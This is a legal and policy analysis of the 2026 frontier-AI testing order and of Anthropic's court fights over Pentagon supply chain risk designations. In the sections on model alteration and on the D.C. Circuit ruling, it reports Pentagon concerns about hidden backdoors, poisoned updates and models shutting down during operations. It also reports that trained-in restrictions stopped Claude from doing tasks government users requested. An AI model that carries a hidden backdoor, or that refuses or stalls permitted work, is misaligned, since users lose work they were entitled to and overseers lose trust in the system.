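Mythos also changed the administration's position on testing before release. An early draft of an executive order would have made government review compulsory, and a later one asked for 90 days of access, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported. Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for three steps:

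1. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will receive the model early.

The 30 days therefore end when a model is released to selected partners, which may be well before its public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that Trump set no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners. It is also unclear whether the government loses its access after 30 days.

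The order covers both inspecting models and using them. The early-access provision calls for appropriate restrictions on how the government uses the model and what it discloses, which suits a period of testing. In another provision, Trump told CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals obtain covered models, where appropriate, for their own defence. Developers would need to know which terms apply, because a model lent for a security test might otherwise end up in routine use.

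Trump cited no specific statute for the framework, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Formally, a developer may decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

The administration finalised the framework by August 3 but did not publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

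The need for secrecy explains only part of this. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long set public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She proposes similar thresholds for AI, a fixed review period after which the developer may release the model, and written reasons with a right of appeal. A developer would then know what it was agreeing to, as meaningful consent requires.

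The White House has since added a separate AI accord, signed by companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and aim to have board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027. These commitments concern the companies' own controls and do not themselves give agencies access to models.

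### Consent under pressure

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The shutdown lasted 19 days. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

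The government did not publish the directive, which Anthropic described as an export control. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called export law a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. But officials may have had a real security concern. According to Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him about a controlled test in which Mythos 5 entered almost all of the agency's cyber systems within hours.

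On June 26, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company had planned an open launch, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

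The timing suggests that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind, but it does not prove that anyone threatened OpenAI. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. One of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, and Just Security argues that large developers gain from helping to decide who receives new models first. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate. The framework is voluntary in the sense that no known rule punishes a refusal. But a developer that refuses must consider what else the same government could do to it, and has no published criteria to consult.

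A company that signs an agreement with the US government under pressure can later argue that duress makes it invalid. In *Rumsfeld v. Freightliner Corp.*, the federal appeals court that hears government contract cases required a company claiming duress to show that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that it had no alternative, and that the government's coercive acts had put it in that position. Pressure is coercive only if it is wrongful, for instance because it violates a statute. Hard bargaining is not enough, so a threat to buy from a competitor would not invalidate an agreement.

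The original testing agreements of 2024 pass this test easily, since nothing suggests that the government threatened Anthropic or OpenAI to get them. Hegseth's ultimatum of February 2026 would be a harder case if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" before the deadline and later asked a court to cancel the agreement. Anthropic's actual refusal suggests that it had an alternative, though an expensive one. The two courts reached opposite results, so whether the threat was wrongful would depend on the statute behind it.

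Few developers would sue to escape an agreement, because the government they sued might be reviewing their next model. By the time they won, officials would already have tested or used the model at issue.

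## Excluding a supplier: two supply chain statutes and two opposite rulings

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's ultimatum, the courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude a supplier that insisted on its own terms. Because Anthropic had refused, they did not have to consider whether an agreement signed under that pressure would bind it. Whether an exclusion is lawful depends on its type, because US law provides several types and sets different conditions for each.

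### Four ways to stop dealing with a supplier

An agency can decline to buy. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private buyer does. Later procurement laws added rules on competition, but an agency can still require that a model come without usage limits. It can also end a contract for convenience, and the supplier may then bid for the next one.

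Debarment is harsher because it excludes a company from new contracts throughout the executive branch, usually for up to three years. An agency can debar a company for reasons such as fraud or serious failure to perform, but the FAR requires the agency to notify the company and let it respond, and forbids using debarment as punishment. Other contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, although they may still buy its off-the-shelf products.

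A supply chain risk designation rests on a finding of danger to government systems, so the agency does not have to prove misconduct. The designation can bar other companies from using a product in their work for the agency. In some cases the agency can act before notifying the supplier, which makes sense when a hostile supplier might use the warning to do damage.

The designation's reach into other companies' work matters because the Pentagon gets much of its access to Claude through contractors and cloud platforms. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying from Anthropic, it might still have received the model inside another company's product. The government made this argument in the California case. Judge Lin replied that officials had not mentioned it when they made the designation, and that the debarment rules already limit subcontracting. Her second reply is weaker, because the exception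 to those limits for off-the-shelf products might cover commercial versions of Claude. But the Pentagon could also have banned the model in the particular contracts where it saw a danger.

In an April brief to the D.C. Circuit, TechNet (2026) and other trade associations argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred Anthropic without the process that debarment requires.

### The wording of the two statutes

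Congress enacted what became Section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attacks on its systems. In 2018 it gave a similar power to all executive agencies in Section 4713. It reused much of the older statute's definition of "supply chain risk" but changed several words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
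| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | The design, integrity, production, operation or maintenance of a national security system, among other stages | The same stages, and also disposal, for "covered articles", which include most information technology |
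| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the article's function, use or operation, or the information in it |
| Who advises the decision-maker | Procurement or other relevant officials; Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, jointly |
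| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, and which purchases the exclusion covers |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice of the recommendation and 30 days to respond, which an agency may postpone if the need is urgent |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, with a discussion of the lesser measures considered | Yes, with a similar discussion |

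A supplier excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

The change from "an adversary" to "any person" widens who might cause the harm, but does not by itself widen what counts as harm. An American engineer who secretly plants malicious code in a product for money may not be "an adversary" but is covered by "any person." Congress could have wanted to cover that engineer without covering a company that openly sells a limited product.

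The verbs matter more. To subvert a system is to undermine it, which suggests hostility. "Manipulate" can mean to influence something by deceitful or unfair means, as when a trader manipulates a market, or simply to handle or control it, as when a surgeon manipulates an instrument. Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit depended largely on which meaning Congress intended.

### The February 27 orders

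The public orders of February 27 went further than either statute. Along with his ban on federal use, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth barred the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and called his decision final.

Hegseth's order, read literally, would have required a cloud company that hosted military data to stop selling Claude to a hospital. Section 3252 does not authorize such a restriction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the Secretary may use it only to exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or the command of forces, and from certain technology bought for them. The definition of that technology excludes equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract.

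The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial dealings. It asked Lin to infer that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no authority to order such a ban. She refused. Hegseth had announced the order in unqualified terms and never withdrawn it, and government lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. The Pentagon could also enforce it without any formal step, by giving contracts to companies that complied. Several law firms had already warned their clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

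Civilian agencies obeyed the president within days. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Government lawyers described these as routine choices among optional products. Lin found instead that eight civilian agencies had issued final orders to carry out an unlawful directive, violating a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority.

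Anthropic also argued that the president had no power to give such an order, but Lin held that the company had not shown that he exceeded his background constitutional authority. Her judgment therefore leaves open whether a president may tell agencies to stop using a product for a lawful reason.

### The formal designations

The March designations were narrower and took a form set by statute. Under Secretary Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, completed a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Two senior officials, including the Chief Information Officer, recommended the Section 3252 designation based on his memorandum, and Hegseth signed on March 3. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), no US company had publicly received such a designation before.

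Hegseth made a separate determination under Section 4713 on the same day. An account in the National Law Review reports that he found a "significant supply chain risk" and an urgent national security interest that required immediate action. The finding of urgency let him exclude Anthropic before hearing its response.

The Chief Information Officer's March 5 removal order covered all the department's systems and networks, as well as defence contractors' current and future contracts. An order this broad fits Section 4713 better than Section 3252, which applies only to national security systems.

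### Whether Anthropic can alter a deployed model

In his memorandum, Michael relied heavily on the danger that Anthropic would interfere with a model already in service. He warned of shutdowns and changes during an operation, hidden backdoors, and a model that could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. In a sworn declaration of March 17, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

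Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, testified that the company could not access a deployed model, and the government offered no evidence to contradict him. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in future updates. When the government sought final judgment, its lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect.

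That left the possibility of a poisoned update, a new version with harmful behaviour hidden in it. The government never explained why pre-deployment tests would miss one. Testing cannot rule one out, however, because evaluators may not think of the situation in which the model would misbehave.

But the Pentagon would face that danger with any developer, so it needed a reason to believe that Anthropic in particular would exploit its position. The reason it gave was that it had lost trust in the company after the negotiations and Anthropic's public statements.

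### Judge Lin's ruling under Section 3252

Michael had argued that Anthropic's contract terms themselves met the statutory definition because they would give the company an "operational veto". Lin rejected this on August 27. She read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and a contract term that a supplier openly insists on is neither. The Senate committee that reported the original bill wrote about counterfeit parts and malicious code. In 2012, the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

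The government also argued that a supplier that had criticised the Pentagon in public and questioned one use of its model might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found no evidence linking that conduct to sabotage. The negotiations had been cordial for months, and Anthropic had taken no action against the operation its executive asked about. She accepted that courts owe the executive branch great deference on such predictions, but concluded that deference could not justify a prediction that had no basis.

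Her reading also protects the rest of procurement law. If an agency could designate any supplier it found difficult or did not trust, it would have little reason to use debarment, which requires notice and defined grounds.

The Pentagon also failed to follow the statute's procedure. Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The six identical notices he sent to congressional committees also lacked the discussion that the statute requires. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote it. He said his office had taken over AI assessments in a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

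Ending the contracts in the ordinary way was the obvious less severe measure to consider, since Anthropic was willing to leave. Lin also concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Officials assembled nearly all their evidence after Hegseth had announced the result, changed their account of the danger during the case, and kept negotiating with the company they had called a threat. She set the designation aside and separately found that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech and due process rights. Her judgment still allows the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

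Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty does matter for planning, because a commander needs to know what a tool will do before relying on it. It is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not show that an adversary might subvert a system, which is the finding that Section 3252 requires.

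### The D.C. Circuit's ruling under Section 4713

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They considered the harm mainly financial, and gave more weight to the danger of a court managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active military conflict.

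On September 25 the same panel upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its neutral meaning of to "arrange, operate, or control" (quoted by The Vanguard USA from Anthropic's petition for rehearing). On this reading a supplier can create a supply chain risk even if its motives are good. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

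The majority applied this meaning to training. Anthropic acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, and the majority reasoned that a developer that does so controls the product's design and operation. According to MeriTalk, the judges noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested. They also cited the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. In the majority's view, these facts made it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

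Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. This is the majority's most persuasive practical point, because a missile defence system that does not respond puts its operators in the same danger whether the supplier acted from malice or principle.

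The evidence for that danger was weaker than the language suggests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and refusals that the company had since resolved. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on which the government relied heavily in California, involved only the commercial model and do not show that Anthropic would secretly retrain a military model to enforce its contract.

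The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no lesser measure would be enough. Anthropic argued that an ordinary termination would have protected the Pentagon without labeling the company a security threat. The judges doubted that the label added much harm, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. They thought a termination for the same stated reasons would have carried the same stigma. In their view, Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

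Two companies with identical contracts could therefore get different results under the two statutes, and to that extent both rulings can be correct. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, because Section 3252 refers to an adversary and to subversion, and Lin had reasonably found no bad motive.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on lesser measures, where the statutes use nearly the same words. Lin looked for evidence that officials had compared the alternatives and found only their conclusion. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a reason for rejecting a detailed review of Claude's uses, but that reason does not fully explain why an ordinary termination would not have been enough, since it could also have removed Claude from every system the Pentagon ran. The majority's better reason is that the exclusion also had to cover contractors' products.

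The courts also treated procedural mistakes differently. Lin held that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the process or the result. She cited the D.C. Circuit's 2026 decision in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The court there refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit majority decided that earlier process would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That may well be true, but the reasoning favors officials who announce a final decision over those who keep an open mind.

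### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under Section 4713. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious additions, and she read it as covering only similar conduct, such as deliberate subversion or deception. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list this way. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that she did not need to decide the free speech claim because she had found no statutory authority for the exclusion.

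Both sides have some support in the text. The majority can point out that Congress had the older definition as a model and replaced "subvert" with a milder word. Congress also added "extract data", which a company might do without any hostile purpose.

But the majority's reading makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant. A supplier that introduces an unwanted function necessarily arranges or controls the product's design. If every such act is manipulation, whatever the motive, Congress had no need to specify malicious ones. The neutral meaning would also cover ordinary manufacturing, since every manufacturer arranges and controls its own designs. Henderson's reading avoids both problems and still gives effect to "any person", because it covers a saboteur of any nationality. It is the better reading of the list as a whole, although the change from "subvert" makes the question close.

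Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements describe different threats. He accepts that such statements are not decisive. They may matter more than usual here, because the dictionary gives two meanings and no basis for choosing between them.

Anthropic raised four objections in its petition of October 13. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice and response protections. The other two objections concerned due process and retaliation for speech. The Vanguard USA reports that supporters had filed 15 amicus briefs, arguments from people outside the case.

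The government responds that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). It can fairly call the facts unusual, since few suppliers have refused a Secretary's demand so publicly, but the definition of a supply chain risk applies to every agency and to almost everything with software in it. Morse predicts a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

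### How far the majority's reading extends

The National Law Review argues that, after the ruling, the government could designate an ordinary software vendor for being able to cut off subscribers who do not pay, or for being able to send updates to software its customers already use.

Suppose the first vendor supplies logistics software to the Pentagon. The vendor is a "person", and by switching off an account it would control the software's operation and deny the Pentagon use of it. Its motive, getting paid, no longer matters, so it meets the majority's definition. It is also able to act and, under its standard terms, will do so.

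The update vendor's position is better. It could send a harmful update, but nothing suggests that it would. Katsas relied on both Anthropic's ability and its willingness to enforce its restrictions, so a later court could distinguish a supplier that has only the ability. The National Law Review's warning is therefore too broad for this vendor. It would become realistic if, for instance, the vendor announced that its next update would disable a feature the Pentagon wanted to keep.

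A company that restricts use only by contract might fall outside the definition. For example, a map publisher that sold the Pentagon a finished set of maps and forbade their use for targeting could not change the maps afterwards. The majority found manipulation in training, which such a publisher does not do. AI developers could not avoid the definition this way, because they make their products by training, and almost all of them train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, which runs its own safety software on the Pentagon's cloud deployment, would also fit the definition if it became unwilling to change that software on demand.

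Even when a supplier meets the definition, a designation is lawful only if officials also find that the exclusion is necessary and that lesser measures are not reasonably available. For the logistics vendor, the Pentagon could pay the bill or require the vendor to continue service during a dispute. A court that reviewed these findings closely would strike down the vendor's designation. The majority's acceptance of a clean break makes that protection less certain, particularly if an official cites urgency and hears the supplier only after designating it.

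Henderson expected suppliers to feel this pressure during negotiations. MeriTalk quotes her as saying that a contractor will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about which activities count as a risk. The threat of designation may be enough to make companies comply, even if no agency designates another one.

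### What contractors may do now

The Section 4713 designation remains in force while the full D.C. Circuit considers the petition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement. Lin's permanent injunction also stands, so the government cannot enforce the February ban on all commercial dealings or the Section 3252 designation.

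The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not itself add a prohibition to anyone's contract. The exclusion reaches a contractor through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, and through contract changes and agency instructions that name Anthropic. The clause forbids a contractor to supply or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The position in early December is as follows:

| Use of Claude by a defence contractor | Position |
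|---|---|
| In a product or service for the Pentagon under a contract that applies the exclusion | Forbidden |
| By staff as a tool for carrying out that contract | Forbidden |
| In a company-wide personnel or accounting system that indirectly supports the contract | Unclear |
| Inside another supplier's software that both defence and commercial staff use | Unclear |
| In separate work for a civilian agency | Allowed, unless that agency's contract forbids it |
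| In commercial work unconnected with the Pentagon | Allowed |

Newsmax reported that an exclusion under Section 4713 could extend from the Pentagon to civilian agencies after an interagency review, which Section 3252 does not provide for.

Many contractors have received requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and the wording of these requests varies. A company might truthfully certify that it does not use Claude to perform a particular contract, but be unable to say the same of its whole business. If it signs the broader statement without checking its suppliers' software, it risks making a false statement to the government.

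For a company with shared staff and systems, removing Claude everywhere may be cheaper than proving which work is defence work. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will do this. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating the measures challenged there would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent. Those measures included the commercial ban, so the figure does not show how much revenue the remaining designation alone would cost. Contractors that drop Claude altogether would still bring about part of the result that Hegseth had no authority to order.

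## Constitutional limits on punishing a company that refuses

An exclusion can violate the Constitution even if it complies with the statute that authorizes it. Anthropic argued in both courts that the government had punished it for its speech and had labeled it a security risk without first hearing its side. Judge Lin agreed on both points, and the D.C. Circuit majority rejected both. In California, the company also argued that the president had acted without legal authority, but it lost on that claim.

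The government starts from a strong position. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.*, steel companies objected to the minimum wages that the government required its contractors to pay, and the Supreme Court held that the requirement invaded none of their legal rights. Anthropic accepted in its complaint, quoted in Reason (2026), that the government need not agree with its views or use its products. Thayer, who sided with the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

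The Constitution limits why an agency may drop a supplier and, in some cases, how. An agency may end a contract because a competitor is cheaper or because it dislikes the licence, but not to silence a critic. At the July 30 hearing in California, a government lawyer was asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer. Lin wrote in her ruling that earlier cases had settled the question.

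### Free speech for government contractors

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended free speech protection to independent contractors, holding that a government may not end their contracts in retaliation for speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its governing board, which ended his contract. The Court gave contractors less protection than ordinary citizens. Courts weigh the contractor's interest in speaking about public matters against the agency's interest in getting its work done, a test the Court first developed for public employees in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968).

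In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to stop serving it because it promoted gun rights. The Court unanimously held that such pressure, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic would similarly have punished the company through its customers and suppliers. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the libertarian Cato Institute joined, also cited a case in which a sheriff had pressed credit card companies to drop a website. Lin cited *Vullo* for the narrower point that a speech claim does not fail merely because the government targeted a company's business relationships.

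Lin decided that the balancing test for contractors did not apply to Anthropic. Barring a company from all federal work and from private dealings with defence contractors goes far beyond managing a contract, and the government's lawyer had conceded that the test covers only decisions to keep or end contractual relationships. She also found that Anthropic would have won under that test, because the measures applied to agencies with no national security role and barred defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on matters unrelated to their military work.

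### The steps of a retaliation claim

A company that claims retaliation has to prove the first three of these points. The government can then defeat the claim by proving the fourth.

1. The company engaged in protected speech.
2. The government did something serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again. The D.C. Circuit asks whether the action was "materially adverse".
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the action.
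4. The government would have done the same without the speech. It is not enough that it lawfully could have.

In California, government lawyers contested the first point, arguing that a dispute over contract terms involved no speech. Lin relied on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated what a public sector union says in contract negotiations with a government as speech on matters of public concern. Anthropic was discussing how far the government should use frontier AI, which matters to many people besides the parties to the contract. The D.C. Circuit also found that the company's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was adverse, so the two courts disagreed only about what caused the exclusion.

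### The two courts' accounts of the cause

Lin found direct evidence of motive in Michael's memorandum of March 2. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and had begun to engage "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and he gave this as one reason why the risk had grown. Katsas found no causal connection between advocacy and exclusion. In the passage that Reason reproduced, he concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". The two judges drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events:

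| Event | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's years of advocacy on AI safety | Part of a public debate that the First Amendment protects | The Pentagon never acted against the company over it, and gave it a contract worth up to $200 million |
| The continued negotiations | Officials sought a deal in private while punishing the company in public | The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay on AI weapons, so it was not retaliating for his views |
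| Hegseth's post of February 27 | Phrases such as "sanctimonious rhetoric" tied the punishment to speech | The insults mattered less than his demand for access for every lawful purpose |
| The timing | The measures came a day after Amodei criticised the government's position in public | The measures came when the talks broke down |

The rulings differ partly because of what each court had to review. Lin also reviewed the president's order and the ban on commercial dealings, whereas the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A disagreement over contract terms can explain why the Pentagon removed a product from its own systems, but it does little to explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to remove it too.

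The courts also considered different speech. The majority asked whether the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's long-standing advocacy of limits on AI, and years of good relations are strong evidence that it was not. Lin asked whether it was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position during the talks. The good relations are much weaker evidence on that question, because an official who tolerated the advocacy might still resent a supplier that publicized a private negotiation.

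Some facts weigh against Lin's conclusion. On February 24, two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and to stop it from working with any other agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. According to the undisputed account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted, the whole threat was conditional on the "all lawful uses" term. Even the broadest measures therefore carried out a threat about the contract. Lin answered that the press had been covering the dispute since January, and that no official had mentioned a supply chain risk before then. But the coverage grew as the talks reached deadlock, so the timing alone cannot show whether the coverage or the deadlock provoked Hegseth.

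Michael's memorandum is better evidence. It lists Anthropic's contract terms, its questions about a military operation and its press statements, so speech was one of several motives. The third step requires speech to be a substantial motive, not the only one, so Lin's conclusion was well supported on the measures before her. The majority treated the refusal alone as the cause, which barely allowed for the possibility of mixed motives.

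On the fourth step, the government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without a public statement. Lin gave two replies. First, the government had told her it feared secret changes to Anthropic's models whatever the contract allowed, and she inferred that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. This reply is weak because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare the company if it accepted them.

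Her second reply was that Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without anyone treating them as a security risk, and that the private talks had stayed respectful. This reply is more persuasive than her first, because the government had the burden of proof and offered little evidence of how it would have treated a less outspoken company. The D.C. Circuit majority did not need to consider this question because it had found no causal link.

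### A silent refusal and a public one

Soon after Anthropic sued, law professor Michael Dorf argued that a refusal is conduct, even when principle motivates it. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that sells the National Park Service humane traps for moving wolves to new habitats. The service asks to use the traps for any lawful purpose, and the company refuses because it suspects the service will kill the animals. If the government then penalises the company, Dorf argues, it is retaliating for a refusal to take part in something, not for speech. He notes that employers with religious objections to covering contraception relied chiefly on a religious freedom statute for the same reason.

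He thought Anthropic might still win by proving that officials had a second motive, and he found evidence of one in their remarks about a "WOKE COMPANY" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

Suppose two AI developers refuse the same "any lawful use" clause. One refuses in a single private sentence and offers to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The other publishes its reasons, and its chief executive gives interviews. If the Pentagon designates both on the same day with the same explanation, neither has a good retaliation claim, because the equal treatment suggests that the refusal was the cause. If the Pentagon designates only the outspoken company, or complains about the interviews in its written justification, that company has a strong claim. The company that refused privately has no speech claim, however harsh its punishment, and must rely on the statute's limits and its right to a hearing.

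The line is harder to draw if the first company explains itself to officials in private. Anthropic claimed a right to express its views "both publicly and to the government", and Lin treated both its private and public explanations as protected speech. But a supplier has to answer in a negotiation, and if an agency could never act on an answer that came with reasons, it could hardly drop a supplier over its terms. The causation test lets the agency act on the refusal, as long as it is not punishing the explanation.

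The First Amendment protects Anthropic's freedom to criticise the Pentagon's terms but gives it little protection for refusing them. A government that announced it would designate every supplier that rejects the clause, and applied that rule evenly, would therefore have a better defence to a retaliation claim than one that singled out a critic.

### Whether a hearing must come before the exclusion

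The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. A company has no property right in a contract it only hopes to win, so an excluded supplier usually bases its claim on harm to its reputation and legal status instead. Courts call this a "stigma-plus" claim, meaning that the government damaged the company's good name and also took away something to which it had a legal right.

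In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), officials posted notices that named people as excessive drinkers and made it illegal to sell them liquor. The Supreme Court held that such people were entitled to notice and a hearing first. For a contractor, the comparable loss is typically the right to compete for government work on the same terms as everyone else. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon's "Chinese military company" label both hurt the firm's reputation and made it ineligible for certain contracts. A simple decision not to renew a contract would normally do neither.

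Once a company has such an interest, courts decide how much process it is due by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with better procedure, and the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Lin accepted that both sides' interests could be substantial, so her decision depended on the risk of error and on whether the Pentagon had to act quickly. She found a high risk of error because Michael had relied mainly on the belief that Anthropic could alter a deployed model, a belief the company could readily have corrected. She found no urgency because the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new version of the model. Secrecy did not explain the lack of a hearing either, since the government later filed the entire administrative record publicly.

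Lin also relied on D.C. Circuit decisions about groups the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. Those decisions required officials to give notice, disclose their unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before acting, unless they could show a particular need for speed. Many foreign companies have no due process rights in the United States, which may be why Congress did not require a prior hearing in Section 3252. Anthropic is an American company with substantial federal business, so Lin held that the Pentagon owed it more process than the statute required.

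In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that a hearing after the exclusion was enough. According to the opinion, the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic that it had been excluded and why, then gave it a fair opportunity to respond. National Law Review adds that the judges accepted the government's need to act quickly, in line with Hegseth's finding of urgency.

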